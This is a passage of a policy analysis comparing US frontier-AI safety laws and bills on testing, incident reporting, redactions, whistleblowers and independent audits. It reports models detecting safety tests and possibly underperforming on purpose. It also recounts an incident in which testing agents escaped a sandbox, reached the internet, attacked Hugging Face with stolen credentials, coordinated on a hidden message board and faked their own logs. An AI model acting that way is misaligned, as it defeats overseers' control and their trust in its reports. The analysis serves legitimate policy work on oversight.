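Drawing out a model's best performance, which researchers call *elicitation*, takes skill, good tools and computing time. In Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve companies, OpenAI scored 90% for describing how it does this, but five companies scored 0%. A weak test result from one of those five might mean that the model was harmless or that the test was poor.

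Some tests are also no longer hard enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a framework set its threshold for autonomous work at 40 hours, these tasks could not show whether the best models had crossed it.

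Models also seem to be getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report in The Decoder summarised on the *AI safety* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI. This matters most for tests of *propensity*, meaning what a model tends to do when nobody stops it. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act with customers. Detection could also affect tests of ability if a model deliberately performs badly, so a poor score on a weapons test is less reassuring than it used to be.

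Finally, a test finds only the kinds of danger its designers thought of. No company scored above 10% on committing to look for entirely new categories of risk before release. Partly for this reason, Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in Biometric Update, says testing before release is important "but it is not enough". He wants governments to collect reports of harm after release as well.

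### What a statute should require

These limits are a reason to change what the law requires developers to prove. A developer can show how thoroughly it searched for dangerous abilities, even though it cannot show that a model has none. A statute could require it to state how many attempts it made, how many hours experts spent, which tools and versions of the model they used, and what failure rate the results can exclude. It would then no longer be enough to report "We found no evidence of uplift", which an evaluator could write after very little testing.

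The law should also specify who bears the burden of an inconclusive result. In the uplift trial above, the developer could treat an interval of 0.8 to 3.7 times as a pass. A better rule would require the developer either to run a larger trial or to apply the safeguards for a model above the threshold. Some harmless models would carry unnecessary filters, which biologists would sometimes find annoying. These drawbacks are tolerable if an unclear result only triggers safeguards, but the harm would be much greater if it blocked release altogether.

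A developer should have to file its thresholds with the regulator before it starts testing, and a weaker threshold should not apply to a model that has already been trained unless the regulator agrees. Companies could still correct a threshold that turned out to be too strict, but they would have to justify the change before it took effect instead of within 30 days afterwards. Minimum requirements like those in section 3(b) would limit how weak the initial thresholds could be. These requirements would have to cover the thresholds and safeguards themselves, as well as the headings in the document, to stop developers from moving their real commitments into a separate voluntary policy.

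The law should give outside testers access to a version of the model without safeguards, enough time to use it, and permission to publish their conclusions with hazardous details removed. Testing should happen before wide internal use as well as before release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess a model's risks before staff use it broadly.

The statute should specify the properties a test must have rather than name particular tests. Congress takes years to amend a law, and a law that had named METR's task suite in January 2026 would have relied by May on a test that could no longer measure the strongest model reliably. A regulator should choose the tests, and under section 3(b) could update the requirements whenever the old ones stopped working.

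## Reports to the public and to government

A regulator cannot act on a test result or a break-in that it never hears about. Under the American laws and bills, information leaves a frontier developer through four channels, each with its own recipients:

- *Transparency reports* go on the developer's website, for anyone to read, when it releases a new or substantially modified model.
- *Critical safety incident reports* go in confidence to a government office.
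- *Internal-use summaries* go to the same office, also in confidence. They cover catastrophic risk from models that a large developer uses inside the company.
- *Whistleblower reports* come from employees. California protects some employees who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior.

### Transparency reports

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, every frontier developer must publish a new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. Small developers do not have to discuss a model's dangers to meet this duty. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in a *system card*, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

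New York requires the same report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois adds a requirement that the summaries be machine-readable, which would help researchers compare companies.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish "each assessment" of catastrophic risk and its results. A later paragraph refers to "the summaries described in this subsection", but the subsection describes none. If the bill means full assessments, readers would learn far more than they do in California. The bill would also let a developer delay publication when it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security gets the report on time. That exception suits deployments for a military customer, but a company that previews a powerful hacking model to selected businesses under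 secrecy agreements might also try to use it.

California's rule on honesty is wider than the federal bill's. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in an interview. The federal bill covers only certain documents. It forbids knowing falsehoods in a transparency report and penalises false information in the disclosure statement that a large developer must file. It also penalises material misrepresentations or omissions in the report that a very large developer submits after an outside assessment. California's rule and the federal rule on transparency reports both make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

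### Which events a developer must report

All four texts list the same basic kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

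The three states require developers to report weight theft and loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone died or was injured as a result. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

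The injury condition also weakens the emergency rule. California requires a warning within 24 hours when a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Suppose a model escapes into a hospital network and is about to switch off ventilators. Unless the escape fits the deception category, it is not a critical safety incident until it injures someone, so on a literal reading California does not require a warning before then. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because loss of control counts as an incident even without an injury.

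| Law or bill | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months |
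| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule agreed with the agency |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule agreed with the Under Secretary |
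| All four, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | Discovering the danger | Law enforcement or, in the states, another suitable authority | Not applicable |

The New York entries are based on Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois entries are based on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### When the clock starts

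SB 53 does not define "discovering". Suppose a model escapes and injures someone, and on March 1 an engineer finds logs that point to the escape. The company investigates, and on March 29 its lawyers conclude that it had lost control of the model. The report is due on March 16 if discovery means finding the logs, and on April 13 if it means reaching that conclusion. Under a 72-hour rule based on reasonable belief, the report would be due on March 4 if the logs were clear enough to support that belief.

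New York Governor Hochul proposed California's terms, under which a developer reports only an incident that has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won a shorter deadline and a lower standard of certainty. But the statute, on the New York State Senate's website, starts the deadline at a determination that an incident has occurred "or" at a reasonable belief that one has, so a developer might claim the right to wait for a formal determination. A court should reject that claim, because reasonable belief nearly always comes first, and letting developers wait would leave the reasonable-belief provision with no effect. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act avoid this ambiguity by starting the deadline at reasonable belief alone.

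Developers often cannot find out what happened within three days, so the first report may be wrong. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. New York's new office can require more information after an incident. Without a compulsory follow-up, a regulator could have only a hurried guess about the cause and no information about the fix.

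A short reporting deadline also doesn't help if a developer fails to read its logs, because the deadline starts only when the developer learns the facts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safety filters off. The tests ran in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched outside software, then moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other techniques.

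*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local, reports findings from the evaluator METR. About 1,200 agents found a secret message board, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

The dates matter for the reporting rules. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 is the source for the attack itself and for July 20:

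- *May*: OpenAI detects irregular activity.
- *July 11–13*: the agents attack Hugging Face.
- *July 16*: Hugging Face announces a breach, without knowing whose system was responsible.
- *July 20*: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably the attackers.
- *July 21*: OpenAI tells the public, a date that Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* also gives.

Cal OES decided that SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four categories of reportable incident plainly do not fit, because the attack did not involve theft of OpenAI's weights, no one was reported injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

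The deception category is harder to dismiss. The law's exclusion covers only deception, and only inside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's description, which says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably does not cover faking logs to mislead the company's own monitors. The state could still argue that cheating on a test did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk". That argument looks weak for agents that escaped, worked together and concealed what they had done, but the statute sets no threshold for "materially".

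The table applies each text as if it had been in force and the models were above the compute threshold. It counts time from July 20.

| Text | Would the attack count? | Report due | Who would have received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES; arguable as deception | August 4 | Cal OES |
| New York RAISE Act | Arguable as deception | July 23 | Department of Financial Services office |
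| Illinois SB 315 | Arguable as deception | July 23 | State agency and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as loss of control | July 23 | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opted in |

All these deadlines fall after OpenAI's public announcement, so a mandatory report would have added detail but given no earlier warning, unless the deadline had been counted from an earlier date.

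The FRONTIER Act might have required OpenAI to report the agents' escape from the sandbox before the attack. The escape would itself be a loss of control, whether or not the agents went on to attack anyone. If OpenAI's staff had seen good evidence of it on July 1, for example, a report would have been due on July 4, a week before the attack. OpenAI could reply that it never lost control because it could always switch the models off, and the bill does not define "loss of control." But a company can hardly claim to have been controlling its agents if it learned of their attack a week after it began.

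Nobody outside OpenAI has established when its staff knew enough. According to Mission Local, the company limited METR and another research group, Redwood, to the period from June 26 to July 13. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the problem. A legal deadline that runs from when a company learns certain facts would give a prosecutor reason to ask what its staff knew and when.

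### Late notice to victims

Hugging Face had to find the intrusion itself, and learned who was responsible days later. If a developer's model breaks into someone else's system, neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to warn the system's owner. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, but that duty falls on the victim, which may not know that an AI developer holds the best evidence.

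Another case took much longer, more than three months, to become public. In early September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. SB 53 did not cover the incident.

The same gap could leave a government uninformed about an attack on its own systems. Suppose an agent in training breaks into a public benefits portal on June 1 and copies 5,000 people's records. The developer sees the evidence on July 10 and concludes on August 1 that its agent was responsible. Nobody is hurt, so the state laws probably require no report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report would be due on July 13 if the evidence supported a reasonable belief that the developer had lost control.

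Even that report would go to the Commerce Department, which could share it only with staff who have "a specific need to know". The bill does not require the Under Secretary to pass it on to the agency that runs the portal. Six weeks after the break-in, that agency might still not know that it had to reset passwords or warn the people affected. SB 53 lets Cal OES forward incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but does not require it to.

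A separate duty to notify the owner of any system a model enters without permission would impose little burden and solve most of this problem. The duty could apply as soon as there is reasonable belief that such an entry has occurred, even if the event is not serious enough for a full incident report.

### Summaries of internal risk

The internal-use summaries are the only regular notice officials get about unreleased models. This notice matters because models can be involved in attacks before they are released. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was a pre-release system that OpenAI described as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

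SB 53 would once have made these risk assessments public. The committee's analysis records that amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries to Cal OES.

The duty is also fairly easy to meet. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that does few assessments has little to report. The developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by telling Cal OES in writing, whereas Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require the government's agreement. Because the summary need only cover assessments, one sent at the end of June 2026 could have omitted the irregular activity that OpenAI had seen in May if no assessment dealt with it.

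### What developers may withhold

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state. Readers, and usually Cal OES, therefore have only the developer's word that a redaction is justified.

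Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would automatically receive an unredacted copy. But the bill adds a ground for redaction, to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", and for documents under section 4 it omits California's requirement that a redaction be necessary. A safety framework consists largely of such mechanisms, so the added ground could cover most of it. A developer has good reason to hide the exact wording of a filter, which an attacker could use, but hiding how many hours of expert attack the filter withstood would mostly protect the company from criticism.

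The bill's procedure for challenging redactions is also limited. The Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Journalists and researchers could not request a review. The procedure covers only reports by independent verification organizations, not transparency reports or safety frameworks. An official could sue to enforce section 4 over redactions in those documents, but the bill gives state attorneys general no right to see the text they would be arguing about.

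Incident reports are even more secret. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, along with the internal-use summaries and employees' reports. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, but even those copies may have redactions (CalMatters, 2025). New York also exempts its reports from disclosure. The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts verifiers' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports. To withhold those, the Commerce Department would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

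There is a good case for keeping incident reports secret for the first few weeks. A report may describe a flaw that other companies have not fixed, and staff will write more frankly if the report will not be published immediately. Because neither reason lasts forever, a law could require publication of each report, with justified redactions, once the developer has fixed the flaw or after a set number of months.

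### Employees who report a danger

Whistleblowers matter more under SB 53 than under a law with inspections. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The protection covers an employee whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and may recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that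 it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from employees. Every month, they must update the employee who made the report. Every quarter, they must share reports with officers and directors, excluding any who are accused in the report.

An OpenAI security engineer who saw agents reach the internet in June could probably have gone to the attorney general under these rules, but the rules would not have protected the engineer for telling Hugging Face or a reporter. Cal OES takes incident reports from the public but is not on the list of protected recipients. California's general whistleblower law fills some of these gaps for employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, but it helps less when dangerous conduct is legal. The amendments to SB 53 removed protection for contractors, which matters if they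 do much of a company's safety testing.

Illinois has similar rules. New York's law has none, and neither does the July FRONTIER Act. An employee could send the Under Secretary a confidential report as a member of the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing the employee if it found out.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. The public has received little such evidence from it so far.

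Developers may include transparency reports in system cards, and the law does not require the state to keep a list of them, so an outsider has to search each company's website. On the default schedule, each large developer would have sent Cal OES three confidential internal-use summaries by the end of September. The law does not require an official count of incidents before January 2027.

The clearest public evidence about incident reporting concerns events that did not have to be reported. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, the German case, or the cases in which Anthropic's and Meta's systems entered other organisations' computers without permission. A Cal OES spokesperson said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is partly reasonable, since an office that receives thousands of trivial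 reports may miss a serious one. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks. But a law can demonstrate risks only if it collects reports of them, and escapes that injure nobody provide warnings with the least harm.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but that does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

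On August 22, OpenAI proposed that California require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would help with developers that never read their logs. As quoted, though, the proposal concerns only monitoring, and developers would still not have to report such conduct to the state unless the legislature also widened the definition of a reportable incident.

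Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to get enough information about serious incidents and still has to decide, among other things, how to sort it. California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If developers have filed only one or two reports, officials will struggle to describe them usefully without revealing which companies filed them. New York's first summary is due from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029.

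## Independent audits and licensed verifiers

A developer's reports to officials mostly contain what it knows and chooses to write down. An auditor can read the logs, question the engineers and compare what the company did with its published plan. Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act both rely on such outsiders.

### Following a plan and having a good one

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires hired experts to attack a model's biological filters for 200 hours before release. They do so, and the filters hold. Someone conducting a compliance audit would confirm the hours from the test logs and report that the company followed its plan. Someone conducting an adequacy assessment would ask whether 200 hours was enough, given that criminals can keep trying for years.

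A second developer promises to test its filters for 1,000 hours, but stops at 900 to meet a launch date and releases its model. It fails the compliance audit even though it tested four and a half times as long as the first developer. Someone who saw only the two audit results would put more trust in the developer that tested less.

Compliance audits are still useful, because a good plan doesn't protect anyone if the company ignores it. They are also easier to carry out than adequacy assessments, because the developer's own plan provides the standard, and accountants and security auditors have long experience checking whether companies follow their procedures. An adequacy assessment needs an external standard, and frontier models have no settled one.

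### The yearly audit in Illinois

SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Levi and colleagues, the audit covers compliance with the whole act and the company's internal controls. An auditor should therefore notice if a developer missed the deadline for reporting an incident to the state, which is 72 hours after learning of it. The auditor must also check whether the developer followed its safety framework, because the act requires it to.

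Under the Illinois bill, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", and so has to decide how many skipped tests or late reports are too many. The report also includes the reasons for any material deviation, the audit staff's names and conflicts of interest, and the methods they used, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill that also describes the Illinois one. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general.

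The first audits may be thin, since Illinois requires developers to have a framework and to hire an auditor starting on the same day. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before then. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. A company that ran its internal safety reviews through its lawyers might claim privilege over documents that the auditor needs.

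The federal compliance audit in section 4(c) of the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is narrower. Each year, an auditor would assess only a large developer's internal controls and whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive an unredacted copy of the report under the bill's general rule on redactions, but the U.S. Attorney General, who would have to sue over a violation, could request only the redacted version.

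Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If Congress passed the federal floor that Rep. Lori Trahan outlined in November, Illinois officials would have to decide whether an audit of the framework alone was rigorous enough.

### How a federal verifier would work

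Section 5 of the July bill would require each very large frontier developer to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to continuously assess its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards.

An applicant for a licence would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached an acceptable level of risk mitigation. Read literally, this is very demanding, because no known set of tests can ensure that a model reaches that level.

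Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first licence goes to an organization that can take on a client. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and that licence came in January 2028, developers could wait until January 2029 to hire an IVO, and its first report might arrive in July 2029. If no applicant ever qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin. If the first licence went to a small IVO with room for only one client, the one-year deadline would still apply to every very large developer, and most of them might find nobody to hire.

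The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and could impose security rules only if they were "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access. This could be valuable. For example, anyone relying on the outside research into the Hugging Face attack needs to know that OpenAI limited the period the research covered.

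**Reporting and replying.** The IVO would decide how often to report, but it would have to report at least once every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The table shows what would follow if a report arrived on March 1.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the IVO how it has fixed, or will fix, the problems | 14 days after receiving the report | March 15 |
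| IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate | 7 days after receiving the reply | March 22 |
| Developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report, including the IVO's opinion | 30 days after receiving the report | March 31 |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report | 30 days after receiving the report | March 31 |

If the IVO determined between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

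If an IVO determined that a model failed the standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order. The deadline runs from the IVO's determination, so an IVO could delay the referral by continuing to ask for more data.

The bill also does not clearly oblige a developer to make the changes that an IVO recommends. Section 5 penalises a developer for failing to reply or to grant access, but not for rejecting the advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These rules might fill the gap, although the mention of licences suggests that Congress may have had the IVOs' own failings in mind.

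The public would also see only part of the exchange. The bill requires the developer to publish the IVO's regular report, but not the IVO's later opinion or any supplemental report. Readers might learn that an IVO had found weak security around a model's weights, but never learn that the IVO considered the company's fix inadequate.

### California's rules for auditors

California does not require audits of this kind. The legislature removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing the bill. In September 2026, the state instead enacted two laws about the people who conduct audits.

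An early version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers a defence to lawsuits over personal injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their model. Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. In the enacted law, an audit under a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

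By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set out how an auditor can apply to be designated an independent verification organization (IVO), the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. A June 2026 version of the bill would have had a new commission write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law requires the agency to consider existing standards and to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

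The press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as "voluntary", and under the statute no developer has to hire an IVO. A Californian IVO is therefore quite different from a federal one. The state designates it as an expert in assessing risk, but it cannot insist on access to a company and has no legal duty to refer dangers to the government.

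Under AB 1405, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register may offer or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. This rule applies from January 1, 2029. To register, an auditor must describe its methods, its certifications and the standards it applies, but does not have to pass a test of competence. The auditor must state in its reports what it did not examine and where it lacked access or evidence, and must keep its supporting documents for ten years.

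The law also tries to keep auditors independent:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though ordinary payment for the audit does not count.
- It may not audit systems or controls that it materially designed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months.
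- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets them start the day after the audit ends, which gives an auditor who hopes for such a job a reason not to displease the company. Accountants with a California licence may follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

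Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements (MLex, 2026). That seems fair, since a legislature that later wants compulsory audits will already have a register of auditors and rules for their conduct.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

A federal IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Section 2(1) of the FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The same standard determines whether an IVO gets and keeps its licence.

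Suppose a model will produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 trillion loss:

expected loss = 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

The benefits are five times the expected loss, so the model passes. The result depends heavily on the probability, however.

| Estimated chance of the loss | Expected loss | Result against $50 billion of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | Passes |
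| 1% | $10 billion | Passes |
| 5% | $50 billion | Fails, because the benefits only equal the risk |
| 10% | $100 billion | Fails |

The bill does not specify who estimates the probability. The IVO would probably do so, using the methods in its licensing plan and getting much of its evidence from the developer. Tests alone cannot determine the probability, because it also depends on attackers and their targets. Two competent IVOs might reasonably arrive at 1% and 10%, and the developer could then hire the one with the lower estimate.

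The standard also does not account for who bears the loss. The developer and its customers would receive most of the $50 billion, while much of the loss might fall on people who had never used the model. Governments often add up gains and losses this way when they decide whether to build a road or approve a medicine. But unlike patients offered a medicine, the victims of a pandemic could not refuse the model that helped to cause it.

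The standard has faults even for someone who accepts adding everything up. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, so it is well worth buying. But the model already passes without it, so on a plain reading the IVO would have no grounds to demand it.

The standard would allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. A model with $500 billion in benefits would pass even with a 49% chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss. An independent verification organization would also apply the standard to one model at a time, so five models could each pass with a 1% chance of catastrophe, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4.9% if the risks were independent.

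The bill also does not specify a baseline for measuring benefits. If a safer competitor already offered 90% of what the new model could do, the new model would add only $5 billion in benefits, less than its expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass only if the IVO counted its total benefits rather than the benefits it added.

It makes sense to consider benefits because every frontier model carries some risk, so a standard of zero risk would prohibit them all, including models that help to develop vaccines or repair faulty software. Congress could keep comparing benefits with risks, but also set a maximum probability of catastrophe and require developers to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If the maximum were 1 in 10,000, the model in the example would exceed it a hundredfold. IVOs would still have to estimate probabilities, but a developer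 could no longer justify an enormous risk by promising large enough benefits.

### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

All these laws and bills let the company choose its own auditor, and the company will normally pay for the audit. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed these arrangements.

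The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put about half of them into a treatment group and left the rest under the old system. Four things changed for the treatment group:

- A plant no longer chose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
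- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants in that group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

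The American laws use few of these remedies.

| Remedy in Gujarat | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No | No | No, the developer picks a licensed IVO | No |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | No | No | Not required, though regulations might add it | No, the client may pay |
| Random repeat checks | No | No | The Under Secretary may order a repeat, but need not | No, though the state may investigate complaints |
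| Pay for accuracy | No | No | No, but a bad IVO can lose its licence | No |

The laws rely mainly on rules about conflicts of interest. Illinois requires auditors to be free of specified conflicts. The FRONTIER Act forbids a compliance auditor and its client from having a financial interest in each other, and both it and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result. The federal bill leaves the details for IVOs to the Under Secretary. These rules would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor could still hope that a clean report would lead to another contract.

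Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework comes closer to the Gujarat reforms. As quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators can remain "financially independent of any given developer". Illinois may already have a way to collect the money. According to Levi and colleagues, its emergency management agency can divide the cost of running the act among large developers through fees. The legislature could extend those fees to cover audits and let the agency choose the auditors.

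The comparison with Gujarat has limits. The experiment tested most of its changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. It also involved hundreds of plants, while only a handful of companies would need an IVO, and random assignment helps less when there are only two or three IVOs to choose from. Most importantly, random repeat checks would work less well for adequacy assessments, because two honest assessors may disagree about a probability. They should work well for compliance audits, because a second auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, much as a second team can take readings from the same chimney to see whether the first team lied.

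### Losing a licence and avoiding a lawsuit

A federal IVO would stay strict mainly because it could lose its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that the IVO's plan was misleading, that the IVO had departed seriously from the plan, lost its independence or broken its duties under section 5, or that technology had made its methods obsolete.

The bill also requires an IVO's licence to be revoked if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer did not implement the fix. The rule is sensible because it gives an IVO a reason to document the problems it finds.

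The threat of losing its licence deters an IVO from leniency only if someone is likely to discover it. Suppose an IVO makes $10 million a year in profit from one developer, would lose that client by writing a strict report, and holds a licence worth $200 million. If a lenient report adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of losing the licence, the expected cost is $4 million, and the IVO does better by being lenient. If frequent repeat checks raise that to ten percentage points, the expected cost is $20 million, and the IVO does better by being strict.

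A regulator might also hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few IVOs. If there were only two, revoking one's licence could leave several developers without an assessor. The rule on obsolete methods could cause this problem quite often, since new models can make a set of tests outdated within months. A power to suspend an IVO from taking new clients, or to give it a deadline for updating its methods, would be easier to use than revocation. Section 7 would at least have the Government Accountability Office report to Congress every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

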